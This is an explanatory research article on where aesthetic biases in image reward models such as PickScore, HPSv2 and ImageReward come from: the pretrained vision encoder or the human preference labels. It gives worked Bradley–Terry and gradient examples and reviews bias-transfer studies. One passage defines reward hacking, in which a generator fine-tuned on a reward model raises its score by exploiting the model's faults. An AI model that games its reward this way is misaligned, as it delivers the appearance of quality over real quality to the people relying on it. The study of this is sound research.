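# Aesthetic biases in image reward models: inherited from the vision encoder or learned from preference labels?

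## How image reward models are built and where a taste can enter

An image reward model is a neural network that takes an image, usually with the text prompt behind it, and returns a number meant to predict how much people would prefer that image. Developers of text-to-image generators use these numbers where asking people would be too slow. Most reward models are built on a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its features). The encoder learned to do this from web images before any preferences were collected.

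Two reward models can score the same pictures and disagree. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, took BrushNet, a generator that fills in missing regions of an image, and trained it further on pairs of its own outputs, with a reward model called PickScore deciding which output in each pair was better. On the benchmark BrushBench, the retrained generator's pictures earned a higher average PickScore than the original generator's, 22.254 against 22.133. Another reward model, HPSv2, scored those same pictures lower than the originals, 27.322 against 27.509. Looking through samples, the authors concluded that HPSv2 favours bright light, rich detail and vivid colour, and PickScore dim light, plain composition and muted colour. (The generator matters too. When they repeated the exercise with a different one, FLUX.1 Fill, both scores rose.)

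Tastes like these, meaning regular patterns in the scores, could come from the encoder's pretraining on web data or from the human choices its developers then trained it on. PickScore and HPSv2 both began as a CLIP encoder of the same size, so this difference between them may come from the human choices. But the two teams also trained different parts of the network and showed people different pictures under different rules. Comparing the two models also can't reveal a taste that both inherited from CLIP, because they wouldn't disagree about it.

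### The encoder and its similarity score

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, joins an image encoder to a text encoder. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) started from a version whose image encoder cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 squares, each 14 pixels wide, passes them through 32 layers, and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers. The text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, usually multiplied by a constant, so it is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions.

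The vectors acquire their meaning through contrastive pretraining. The training program draws a batch of image–caption pairs from the web and computes the similarity of every image with every caption in the batch. For image *i*, the loss is

−log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of image *i* with caption *j*, and τ is a learned constant, the temperature. The loss is small when the image's own caption beats all the others. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption against all the images. Over many batches this pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

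The network learns whatever features help to tell captions apart, without any labels for which of two pictures looks better. But if web captions use "stunning" more often for saturated sunsets than for grey car parks, saturation is one of the features it learns.

CLIP without fine-tuning is a weak predictor of human preference. On the test set of Wu, Hao and colleagues, its scores match the human choice 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

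### From choices to scores

To improve on that, developers collect preference labels, which are people's choices between images or rankings of them, usually for images made from the same prompt. Preference training then adjusts the network until its scores agree with the labels. It may adjust the encoder, the head (a small final part that turns features into a score), or both. A frozen encoder keeps its pretrained weights while only the head is trained.

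The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons. If picture A has score *r*(A) and picture B has score *r*(B), the model puts the probability that a person chooses A at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

and the training loss for one label is −log P(chosen over rejected).

If two pictures score 21.8 and 21.0, the gap is 0.8 and the model gives the first picture a 69% chance of winning. The loss is 0.37 if the annotator chose the first picture and 1.17 if the annotator chose the second. The push on the weights is also more than twice as strong in the second case, because it is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen (0.31 in the first case, 0.69 in the second). If the first picture won and one training step widens the gap to 1.0, its predicted chance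 rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. On the same scale, the PickScore gap of 0.121 between the two sets of BrushNet pictures is a slight preference repeated over a whole benchmark, equivalent to a 53% chance for a single pair.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, train on exactly this loss, splitting each ranking of four to nine images into pairs. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, the work behind PickScore, and Wu, Hao and colleagues apply an equivalent form to CLIP's own similarity score. (For a tie, Kirstain and colleagues set the target at half and half.)

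The loss depends only on the difference between the two pictures' scores. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. The labels also record which picture won but not why. If a rater chose a picture for its better-drawn hands and it was also brighter, the model can learn to reward brightness as well.

### The scorers in use

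| Scorer | Encoder | Head | Encoder frozen? | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics predictor (2022) | CLIP ViT-L/14, image side only | small added network | yes | ratings from 1 to 10 of photographs and generated images |
| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP | new multilayer perceptron | 70% of layers | 136,892 pairs, hired annotators |
| PickScore (2023) | CLIP-H | none; the similarity is the score | no | 583,747 training examples, users of a web app |
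| HPSv2 (2023) and its later release HPSv2.1 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | none; the similarity is the score | first 12 of 32 image layers | 798,090 choices, hired annotators (figure for HPSv2) |
| MPS (2024) | CLIP | – | – | human comparisons along several dimensions |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Qwen2-VL-7B, a language model that accepts images | – | – | 1.5 million annotated pairs |

The LAION-Aesthetics predictor differs from the other reward models. According to *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), its head was trained on absolute ratings and receives no prompt. It therefore cannot distinguish a dark picture that somebody asked for from one that came out dark by accident. The same paper describes the head as a multilayer perceptron, a small stack of layers, while *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as linear.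 Either way, the head is far smaller than the encoder beneath it.

BLIP, the encoder in ImageReward, also learned from images with text, but Xu and colleagues combine its image and text features through cross-attention. The text layers use image features while processing the text, instead of the model comparing two final vectors. HPSv3 departs further from that comparison because it is built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, so "the encoder" also includes everything that model learned from text.

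For some datasets, the label count greatly overstates the number of independent judgments. HPSv2's training set contains 645,090 choices, but they come from 107,515 rankings of four images, each made by a single annotator, and each ranking yields six pairs.

How much of the work does the encoder do before preference training touches it? Wu, Hao and colleagues ran a useful check. With 20 image layers free to change, HPSv2 reached 83.27% accuracy on their test set. With no image layer free, and only text layers learning, it still reached 78.37%. Since untouched CLIP starts at 65.1%, more than two thirds of the gain came without changing how the network represents pictures. Much of what people's choices depend on was evidently in CLIP's features already, and the labels mainly had to point to it. (That is a result about accuracy. Whether the biases behave the same way is another matter.)

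These models are old by the field's standards, but researchers are still auditing them. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (October 2026), Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett test the LAION predictor, ImageReward, PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. Abdel Magid and colleagues, writing in April, focus on models from 2022 and 2023. HPSv3 has become established since its release. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) report 76.9% accuracy on their own test set, a margin of 19.3% over HPSv2 and 17.2% over PickScore. Shen and colleagues also use UnifiedReward, a 2025 model that scores both image generation and image understanding. VisionReward, also from 2025, scores preference by rating qualities such as lighting, colour and detail separately and adding up the ratings.

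### What the scores are for

The earliest of these uses was filtering training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion, the open generator behind much of this research, selected its training images with the LAION predictor.

Researchers also rank generators by average score. Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward ranked six generators in the same order as human judges did, while CLIP's ranking had a correlation of only 0.60 with the human one. A scorer can also pick the highest-scoring image from many that one generator makes for the same prompt. Kirstain and colleagues found that people preferred PickScore's selections to CLIP-H's 71.3% of the time and to an aesthetics predictor's 85.1%.

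The score can also be used to fine-tune the generator. Xu and colleagues update the generator's weights directly using the gradient of the score, while Shen and colleagues use scores to build pairs of better and worse images and train on those. In their audit, Abdel Magid and colleagues use a related method that keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the random noise from which the generator starts.

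A bias in the reward model does more harm in fine-tuning than in ranking. In a ranking, it moves a generator up or down the table. Fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts the generator to raise its score, which can lead to reward hacking, in which the generator gets a higher reward by exploiting faults in the reward model rather than by making better images.

### Where a taste can enter

Abdel Magid and colleagues trace bias in reward models to the generators and prompts used to make the training images, to human preferences, and to the models' architecture and training procedure. These categories are too broad to show whether a model inherited a taste from its vision encoder or learned it from preference labels.

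A taste can first enter through the pretraining data. OpenCLIP, the project that trained HPSv2's encoder, used LAION-2B, a collection of roughly two billion captioned web images assembled without annotators. People post photographs they are pleased with and caption them accordingly.

The encoder's design also limits what a reward model can score. Shrinking an image to 224 pixels a side removes fine detail, so a score computed from the smaller image cannot depend on that detail, regardless of the labels. The effects of design and pretraining data are hard to separate because a new encoder has usually been trained on different data. When Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on CLIP instead of BLIP, accuracy fell from 65.14% to 62.98% with the same full set of labels. BLIP with labels for about a thousand prompts did slightly better than CLIP with labels for about eight thousand. They measured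 only accuracy, so the comparison shows that the encoder matters but not whether the two models' tastes differed.

A taste can also enter through the images shown to annotators. Generators have their own visual styles, and people can only choose between the pictures on offer. Users of the Pick-a-Pic app saw outputs from a few models in the Stable Diffusion family at varying guidance scales (a setting for how hard the generator pushes towards the prompt), and they usually preferred a scale of 9 to a scale of 3. Any visual side effect of high guidance therefore enters the labels as a trait of preferred images. Prompts can also skew the images towards particular styles. About 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, the collection from which ImageReward drew, name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of a portfolio site. Wu, Hao and colleagues considered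 the prompts so skewed that they had ChatGPT remove such style words before generating images for HPSv2.

A CLIP-based score also influenced the images that annotators compared. The LAION predictor, a head on CLIP, filtered the training data of Stable Diffusion, which then generated many of those images.

Preference labels depend on who makes the choices. Kirstain and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, who had written the prompts and wanted the pictures. Wu, Hao and colleagues employed 57 contractors without special training in art. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that annotators for HPSv3 first had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists, and that only pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators went into training. This filtering makes the labels more consistent, but it also discards the pairs on which people disagree, which is where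 an unusual taste would show up.

Finally, a taste can enter through the instructions given to raters. Pick-a-Pic told users to click the image they personally preferred. The HPSv2 guidelines tell raters to rank an image higher if it is clearly more appealing and better made, even if the other fits the prompt better. In their example, the cat should have two horns, but a clean picture that gives it elf ears ranks above a badly distorted one. Xu and colleagues asked for agreement with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, which sounds less focused on looks, but their definition of fidelity includes being "aesthetically pleasing". Mannering and colleagues found that wording of this kind changes how much raters reward attractive faces.

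An *aesthetic bias* is a systematic change in score caused by a visual property not specified in the prompt, all else being equal. It is *inherited* if it exists because of the pretrained encoder and would differ with another encoder and the same labels. It is *label-derived* if it exists because of the preference labels and would differ with other labels and the same encoder. Pretraining data and encoder design can produce inherited biases. The images shown to annotators, the annotators' choices and the instructions they receive all act through the labels, so any bias they produce counts as label-derived, even when a CLIP-based filter shaped the images, as with Stable Diffusion.

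Both claims can be tested by swapping the labels or the encoder, and a bias that passes both tests has no single source. Suppose annotators reward polish and are indifferent to brightness, while the encoder represents polished pictures and bright pictures in nearly the same way. The reward model will then score bright pictures too highly, and changing either the labels or the encoder would remove the excess.

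Freezing the encoder also doesn't show, by itself, whether a bias came from the encoder or the labels. In the LAION predictor, CLIP's weights stayed fixed, but the head learned from people's ratings, many of them of photographs on a photography site. Taylor and colleagues, whose audit Mannering and colleagues cite, find that the predictor scores images of women higher than images of men. Either CLIP or the trained head could be responsible for that difference.

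### A correct prediction that is also a bias

If 60 people in 100 prefer the more vivid of two otherwise identical pictures, Bradley–Terry training will give the vivid one a score about 0.41 higher, which corresponds to a 60% probability that a person prefers it. This gap correctly predicts how often people choose the vivid picture, so a reward model without it would score lower on accuracy.

Reward models do very well by that measure. HPSv2 agrees with the test labels 83.3% of the time, while two annotators agree with each other 78.1% of the time. Wu, Hao and colleagues explain that their model has learned the average preference of many people, which can be a better guide than any one person's. PickScore reaches 70.5% and human judges 68.0%, although Kirstain and colleagues point out that those judges did not know what the original user had in mind.

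A reward model can predict annotators' preferences accurately and still exaggerate them when its scores are used to select images. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer the more vivid of two pictures, and the model's scores correctly predict that split. Picking the higher-scoring picture discards the predicted probability and selects the vivid one every time, so the 40 people who preferred the other picture never see it. Fine-tuning a generator on the score goes further, since the generator can make pictures more vivid than any the annotators compared.

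Guo and colleagues make this objection most forcefully. They think the models are doing what their developers trained them to do, which is to serve an imaginary average person, rather than failing technically. They accept that general preference may be a reasonable default, but object to applying it when a user has asked for something else. Their best-known example is Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which HPSv3 scores at 5.23, while polished AI images can reach 10 to 15. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bradley–Terry training does not make scores comparable across prompts. Their better test holds the prompt fixed. They collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur, grain and harsh exposure, wrote prompts that asked for those effects, and had a generator make clean versions without them. Given those prompts, HPSv3 still scored the clean versions 5.90 points higher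 on average than the photographs.

Majority taste does not justify that result, since the user had already stated in the prompt what they wanted. Kirstain and colleagues found a milder form of the problem when they introduced PickScore. Where PickScore disagreed with the original CLIP-H, it often chose the better-looking picture, sometimes even when that picture matched the prompt less well.

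## What theory says an encoder can pass on

An encoder can affect which images a reward model scores highly even when preference training works exactly as intended. It can supply a score that already ranks images, make some features easier to learn than others, or fail to encode some properties at all.

### Existing scores, prominent features and blind spots

PickScore and HPSv2 inherit a complete scoring rule from CLIP. Both use CLIP's similarity as their score, so they can rank any two pictures before preference training. If CLIP scores the more vivid of two pictures higher, PickScore does too before that training. Preference training then adjusts the ranking, but it is short. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore for 4,000 steps of 128 examples, or 512,000 examples in total, which is less than one pass through their training set. The run took under an hour on eight GPUs. Wu, Hao and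 colleagues used the same number of steps and batch size for HPSv2.

ImageReward's scores are arbitrary before training, because Xu and colleagues put a new head on BLIP and drew its weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. Another random draw would rank the pictures differently. The model still inherits BLIP's features, some of which vary a lot between pictures and are easy for a simple head to read. Training tends to pick up these prominent features first.

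Blind spots are properties that the encoder discards, such as the fine detail lost when an image is shrunk to 224 pixels a side. A head on a frozen encoder can't learn a preference for them, but a blind spot can still cause a bias in a different property. Suppose annotators reject pictures with mangled fingers, the encoder doesn't capture fingers, and the generators that draw good fingers also happen to make brighter pictures. Brightness is then the only feature that helps the head predict the annotators' choices, so the head learns to reward brightness.

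### What a label changes when the encoder is frozen

For the simplest kind of head, a weighted sum of features, a short calculation shows which starting tastes the labels can reach. Write the score of picture *x* as

*r*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

where φ(*x*) is the list of features and *w* the list of weights. For one labelled pair, let Δ = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected). The Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(*w* · Δ), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), and its gradient with respect to the weights is

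∇*L* = −(1 − σ(*w* · Δ)) Δ

Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient. With step size η, a step on a batch of labels gives

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + η Σᵢ (1 − σ(*w* · Δᵢ)) Δᵢ

The bracket is the probability that the model had given to the outcome that did not happen. Every change to the weights is therefore a sum of feature differences within labelled pairs. Now take any direction *u* in feature space along which no pair differs, so that *u* · Δᵢ = 0 for every pair. Each step adds nothing in that direction, and

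*u* · *w*(final) = *u* · *w*(start)

A weight along which no pair differs keeps its starting value, however many labels there are and however long training runs.

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) makes nearly the same argument about ordinary classifiers, where the updates stay within the span of the training examples. Preference training is more restrictive because only the differences between the two images in each pair count. For example, a dataset may contain two equally dark images of a moonlit alley for one prompt and two equally bright images of a snowfield for another. Brightness varies enormously across this dataset, but the labels carry no information about whether people like it.

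A statistical result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, leads to the same place. They assume fixed features, a linear reward and choices that follow Bradley–Terry, and they bound the error of the fitted weights ŵ:

‖ŵ − *w*\*‖_Σ ≤ *C* √((*d* + log(1/δ)) / *n*), where Σ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ

Here *w*\* are the true weights, *d* is the number of features, *n* the number of labels, *C* a constant and δ the probability that the bound fails. The distance on the left counts an error only in directions where pairs differ. More labels tighten the bound in those directions, but errors in other directions have no limit. These errors can lead to poor choices. Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which picking the option with the highest fitted reward gives, on average, a true reward at least 0.1 below the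 best achievable, however many labels there are.

Among several hundred thousand real pairs, some will differ at least slightly along almost any direction, so an inherited bias is more likely to fade than to stay fixed. It fades slowly where the differences are small. Under plain gradient descent, the correction to a wrong weight grows with the square of the typical difference, so if pairs differ a tenth as much in one feature as in another, training corrects that feature's weight about a hundred times more slowly. AdamW, the optimiser used for HPSv2, narrows this gap by taking relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights at every step, does little to remove biases that the labels don't correct. At HPSv2's settings, 4,000 steps of decay would shrink an unused weight by less than 0.5%.

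How the developers build the pairs therefore matters. For the first Human Preference Score, Wu, Sun and colleagues used groups of images that shared every generation setting except the random seed. Brightness could still vary from seed to seed, but much of the generator's house style would be common to the whole group and cancel out. In HPSv2's dataset, each pair compares images from two generators, or a generated image with a photograph. Those labels can affect many more of CLIP's initial biases, but they also combine all the differences between one generator and another.

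### Brightness and match to the prompt

Suppose a head has two features, brightness and match to the prompt, with starting weights of 0.5 and 1. The annotators care only about match. When one picture matches the prompt better by one unit, 90 out of 100 annotators choose it.

In the first case, both pictures in every pair are equally bright. When the better match wins, Δ is 0 for brightness and 1 for match. The model had given that outcome a 73% chance, so a step of size 1 raises the match weight by 0.27, to 1.27, and leaves the brightness weight unchanged. After many labels the match weight settles near 2.20, the gap at which Bradley–Terry predicts a 90% win rate, while the brightness weight is still 0.5. If two pictures match the prompt equally well, the model therefore gives the one that is a unit brighter a 62% chance of winning, although no annotator ever compared pictures that differed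 in brightness. This bias is entirely inherited. The brightness weight would have stayed at zero under the same labels if the encoder had started it there.

The bias has nevertheless weakened relative to match. A unit of brightness was worth half a unit of match at the start and about 0.23 at the end. A test on pairs that differ only in brightness would therefore show the preference for brightness intact, but a ranking of ordinary pictures would show less of it than before, because those pictures also differ in match.

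Now suppose both weights start at zero and the better-matching picture is also always one unit brighter, so that Δ is 1 for both features. The first step adds 0.5 to each weight, and the weights keep rising together because their gradients are equal. Both settle at 1.10. If two pictures match equally well, one that is a unit brighter now has a 75% chance of being preferred. Training on these labels has created a preference for brightness that neither the annotators nor the encoder had, and in this example it is stronger than the inherited one.

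*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general case for language models trained with the same logistic loss. A spurious feature can gain weight because winners have more of it than losers on average, or because it correlates with a feature that people do care about. Both causes depend on the source of the pairs, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't remove the problem. If brightness sometimes varied independently of match, and the match feature captured everything the annotators responded to, a fully converged fit would return the brightness weight to zero. But real encoders don't capture everything people see, and PickScore and HPSv2 are each trained for less than one full pass through their labels.

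Ties between pictures that differ only in brightness can provide the evidence that the equal-brightness pairs lacked, namely that brightness doesn't affect preference. If two pictures differ by one unit of brightness and nothing else, and each wins half the time, the gradient in the analysis by Moya and colleagues is ½ tanh(*b*/2), where *b* is the brightness weight. Training on such a tie moves the weight toward zero, whatever its sign, and the gradient is zero once the weight is. One step of size 1 takes the surviving weight from 0.5 to 0.38. Pick-a-Pic lets users declare a tie, but the two pictures will rarely have differed in brightness alone.

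The same arithmetic explains why a feature's prominence in the encoder matters to a model like ImageReward. Suppose vividness and well-drawn hands predict people's choices equally well, but the encoder represents vividness on a scale three times as large, so that Δ is 3 for vividness and 1 for hands. If both weights start at zero, the first training step gives vividness three times the weight of hands. Its differences are also three times as large, so it supplies nine tenths of the gap in score, and it keeps that share as long as the two features vary together. This would happen even if the annotators had based their choices on the hands. With the scales reversed, the same labels would have produced a model that mostly rewarded well-drawn hands. Xu and colleagues report that ImageReward converged rapidly and then overfitted, which would leave less prominent features little time to catch up.

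### When the encoder trains too

If preference training also updates the encoder, the features change while the head is learning to use them. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies this in a two-layer linear network with output *v* · *Bx*, where the matrix *B* is the encoder and the vector *v* is the head. The gradient for *B* contains the training inputs as a factor, so training doesn't change the encoder's response along input directions absent from the training data. With preference labels, the same holds along directions in which no pair of images differs.

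The head keeps moving, however, and it multiplies the encoder's response. A starting taste can therefore change size without any label bearing on it. To see this, suppose the encoder no longer reports brightness and match separately but only a blend, match plus half of brightness, and the head is a single multiplier that starts at 1. The initial taste is the same as before, 0.5 for brightness against 1 for match, and so are the labels, with equally bright pairs and 90% of annotators choosing the better match. The outcome depends on what training can change. (The last row assumes small steps.)

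| What training can change | Final match weight | Final brightness weight | Predicted chance for the brighter of two equal matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate weights for brightness and match | 2.20 | 0.50 | 62% |
| only the multiplier on a fixed blend | 2.20 | 1.10 | 75% |
| the multiplier and the blend | 2.20 | 0.74 | 68% |

If the blend is fixed, training can widen the gaps in match only by raising the multiplier, which also increases the effect of brightness on the score. If the blend can change too, some of the widening happens inside the encoder and affects match alone. Freezing an encoder can therefore more than double an existing aesthetic bias that no label supports. PickScore has such a multiplier, the temperature constant it took from CLIP, although Kirstain and colleagues trained it together with the encoders.

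Experiments with image classifiers fit this theory fairly well. Salman and colleagues planted a bias by pretraining a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures. They then retrained the network on other datasets without squares. When they added the square to test pictures, the network misclassified more of them than a network pretrained without the squares. The effect was strong when they retrained only the last layer, and weaker but still present when they retrained every layer.

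They also tried to remove the bias by adding squares to the new training data at random, so that a square carried no information about the class. Retraining all layers removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it. This is probably because the frozen layers had mixed the square into features that the new task needs, so the last layer could not drop the square and keep those features.

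*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) provides the best evidence that inherited bias fades with fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky pretrained one network to tell men from women and others to recognise less gendered attributes such as hats, then fine-tuned all layers of each to recognise 11 further attributes in photographs of faces. They measured bias as the gap in false positives between women and men. With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the gender-trained network was no more biased than the others on seven attributes and more biased on four. The difference disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The inherited bias lasted longer where gender was easier to see than the attribute, and where the two were correlated in the fine-tuning data. Modestly rebalancing that data could cut the bias almost in half.

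By that standard, half a million preference labels should remove nearly all of the encoder's bias, but there are reasons to think they may remove less. Wang and Russakovsky trained every layer, and suggest that frozen layers explain why Salman and colleagues found biases that survived balanced data. HPSv2 and ImageReward each keep part of the network frozen. Preference labels are also less specific than attribute labels, because they record only which picture was preferred and not which feature the network should detect. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that differences between base models persist in language reward models trained on matched preference data.

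### Does contrastive similarity penalise detail?

None of this specifies which aesthetic bias an encoder would start with. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that contrastive pretraining produces a penalty on visual detail that the prompt doesn't mention, and that PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all inherit this penalty.

Their argument divides the information in an image *v* into the part it shares with the text *t*, written *I*(*v*;*t*), and the rest, *I*(*v*|*t*), which includes texture, atmosphere and background. They then approximate CLIP's score as

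CLIP(*v*,*t*) ≈ *I*(*v*;*t*) / √( *I*(*t*) · (*I*(*v*;*t*) + *I*(*v*|*t*)) )

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain picture that covers all 4 and adds 4 more scores 4/√(4 × 8), or 0.71. A richer picture that covers the same 4 and adds 12 scores 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.50. While generators still get prompts wrong, better pictures cover more of the prompt, which raises the numerator and the score. Once generators get prompts right, further improvement mostly adds detail that isn't in the prompt, which lowers the score.

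Ba and colleagues do not derive the formula, and a cosine between two learned vectors has no general connection to quantities of information. A geometric version of the argument does make sense. If an image vector has one component along the text vector and another at right angles to it, lengthening the second lowers the cosine. But this requires the encoder to record detail that the text doesn't mention and to place it at right angles to the text vector. Ba and colleagues also say that contrastive training makes encoders extract only minimal discriminative information from an image, and an encoder that had discarded the unmentioned detail could hardly penalise it. Whether the image vector contains that detail has to be measured.

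They do supply measurements. For each prompt, they took a rejected picture and a preferred one from the Pick-a-Pic data. They then had language models add suitable style and detail to the prompt, and used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a much newer generator, to make a third, richer picture from it. They call the 360,000 richer pictures Pick-High. In the first column below, a scorer is correct if it ranks the preferred picture above the rejected one. In the second, it is correct if it ranks the richer picture above the preferred one.

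| Scorer | Preferred above rejected | Richer above preferred |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| BLIP, contrastive similarity | 63.3% | 48.4% |
| BLIP, separate matching classifier | 63.9% | 58.3% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| LAION-Aesthetics predictor | 50.9% | 77.8% |

CLIP's 52.8% is close to chance. If CLIP strongly penalized detail and nothing offset that penalty, the figure would be well below 50%. The newer generator may also follow prompts better, which could cancel out the penalty, but the table can't separate the two effects.

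PickScore is harder to reconcile with the claim of inheritance. It began as a CLIP similarity score, and after preference training it favours the richer picture three times out of four. HPSv2 has moved nearly as far. Neither model had seen a Pick-High picture in training. The comparison with CLIP is imperfect, since Ba and colleagues cite OpenAI's original CLIP and PickScore started from a larger, retrained version. If there was an initial penalty, ordinary preference labels were enough to outweigh it. ImageReward fits the claim better. Its 58.0% is almost exactly what BLIP's matching classifier achieves without preference training, as one might expect from a model with most of its layers frozen. But ImageReward also had the fewest labels of the three, so freezing may not be the explanation.

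The LAION predictor does best of all, and it reads nothing but frozen CLIP image features. Whatever distinguishes the richer pictures is therefore present in CLIP's representation, and a small head can find it. So if CLIP has a problem with rich pictures, it lies in the comparison with the text and not in a blind spot of the image encoder. (The same predictor is at chance on the pairs that people actually judged.)

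A second set of figures, from the appendix, gives the penalty more support because it holds the generator fixed. Ba and colleagues ran 800 prompts through six generators, once as written and once in expanded form. Average CLIP and PickScore scores were lower with the expanded prompts for all six. For SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, CLIP fell from 0.367 to 0.338 and PickScore from 21.853 to 21.789. On PickScore's scale, that drop is equivalent to a 48% chance of winning instead of 50%. The largest drop, for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, is equivalent to 43%. A small effect therefore seems to remain after preference training, but it may not be a penalty on detail. A weak generator given a long prompt can fail to depict the original subject, and the image would then deserve a lower score.

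Users of Pick-a-Pic chose between the preferred and the rejected picture, but nobody ranked the richer Pick-High pictures against them. That ranking follows from how Ba and colleagues made the pictures. Experts checked a random sample of 1,000 items and found that 97% of the prompts and 95% of the images met the requirements, but this only tested whether the procedure had produced the intended pictures. When Ba and colleagues trained their own scorers, ICT and HP, as a remedy, they gave every richer picture a perfect target score for its match to the text. Both models then ranked the richer picture first in 100% of test cases, which suggests that pictures from the newer generator are easy to recognise, whether or not people prefer them.

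The assumption is probably right more often than not, given how far generators had advanced. But it means the second column measures agreement with a rule rather than with people. If a quarter of users would have preferred the plainer picture, perhaps because they had asked for something plain, a scorer that matched every user's choice would get 75% on this test, almost the same as PickScore.

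## What encoders favour before any preference training

Researchers use two main methods to look for an encoder's initial aesthetic biases. One is to compare a picture with opposed phrases, such as "good photo" and "bad photo", and see which it matches more closely. The other is to fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the encoder's features, to predict human ratings. Both methods produce scores that correlate with human taste, but only the phrase comparison can reveal a bias that the encoder had before anyone supplied ratings.

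### Comparing a picture with "good photo" and "bad photo"

Wang, Chan and Loy (2022), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, turned CLIP into a picture scorer without training it on any ratings. Their method encodes the picture and the two phrases, computes the cosine similarity of the picture with each phrase, and combines the similarities *s*₁ (good) and *s*₂ (bad) into

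score = exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but it compares two phrases for one picture instead of two pictures for one prompt. If the similarities are 25 and 23 after CLIP's usual scaling, the score is 0.88. The score depends only on how far the picture lies along the direction from "bad photo" to "good photo", and pretraining alone determined that direction. Using a single phrase works much worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to ambiguity, since "a rich image" could show a lot of content or a lot of money.

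On KonIQ-10k, a collection of everyday photographs that people had rated for technical quality, CLIP's scores had a rank correlation of 0.695 with the ratings (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). The best networks trained on such ratings reach about 0.92. In a separate set of smartphone pictures, CLIP gave its highest scores to photographs with clear detail and its lowest to blurred ones with little contrast. CLIP therefore has at least one bias before preference training, towards sharp pictures over blurred ones.

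The result depends heavily on wording. The correlation fell from 0.695 to 0.116 with "a photo of good" and "a photo of bad", and to 0.537 with "high quality photo" and "low quality photo". To reach 0.695, Wang and colleagues also removed CLIP's positional embedding, which encodes where each part of a picture lies, so that the network could take pictures of any size. With the embedding in place, which requires pictures to be 224 pixels a side, the same network and phrases gave 0.383. PickScore and HPSv2 also work at 224 pixels, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

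Hentschel, Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *CLIP knows image aesthetics*, ran a similar test for beauty rather than technical quality. They used AVA, a set of about 255,000 pictures that members of a photography contest website had rated from 1 to 10. They inserted 27 words of praise and 12 of criticism into the phrase "a … picture" and tried all 324 pairs of praise and criticism. The best pair for ranking pictures, "outstanding" and "horrible", reached a rank correlation of 0.435 on held-out pictures. Adding object names to the phrases, so that CLIP compared a dog picture with "outstanding" and "horrible" pictures of a dog, raised this to 0.539.

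These figures are a best case, because Hentschel and colleagues chose the words by how well they matched the votes on the training pictures. On the simpler task of judging whether a picture's average vote was above five, their best fixed pair was right 72.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% for always answering yes. CLIP's scores for how outstanding a picture is therefore agree only moderately with contest voters' ratings.

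### Fitting a probe to human ratings

A linear probe starts from the ratings. The researcher runs each picture through the frozen encoder, records its features φ(*x*), and looks up its average human rating *y*. A regression then finds the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *w* · φ(*x*ᵢ) − *b*)²

often with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). The last step is to correlate the predictions with ratings of pictures that the regression has not seen.

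Hentschel and colleagues fitted such probes on several encoders to predict the AVA votes. Some of the encoders were trained on captioned web images, as CLIP is, and others to recognise objects in ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Images | Rank correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP's captioned images | 400 million | 0.683 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-21k object labels | 14 million | 0.574 |
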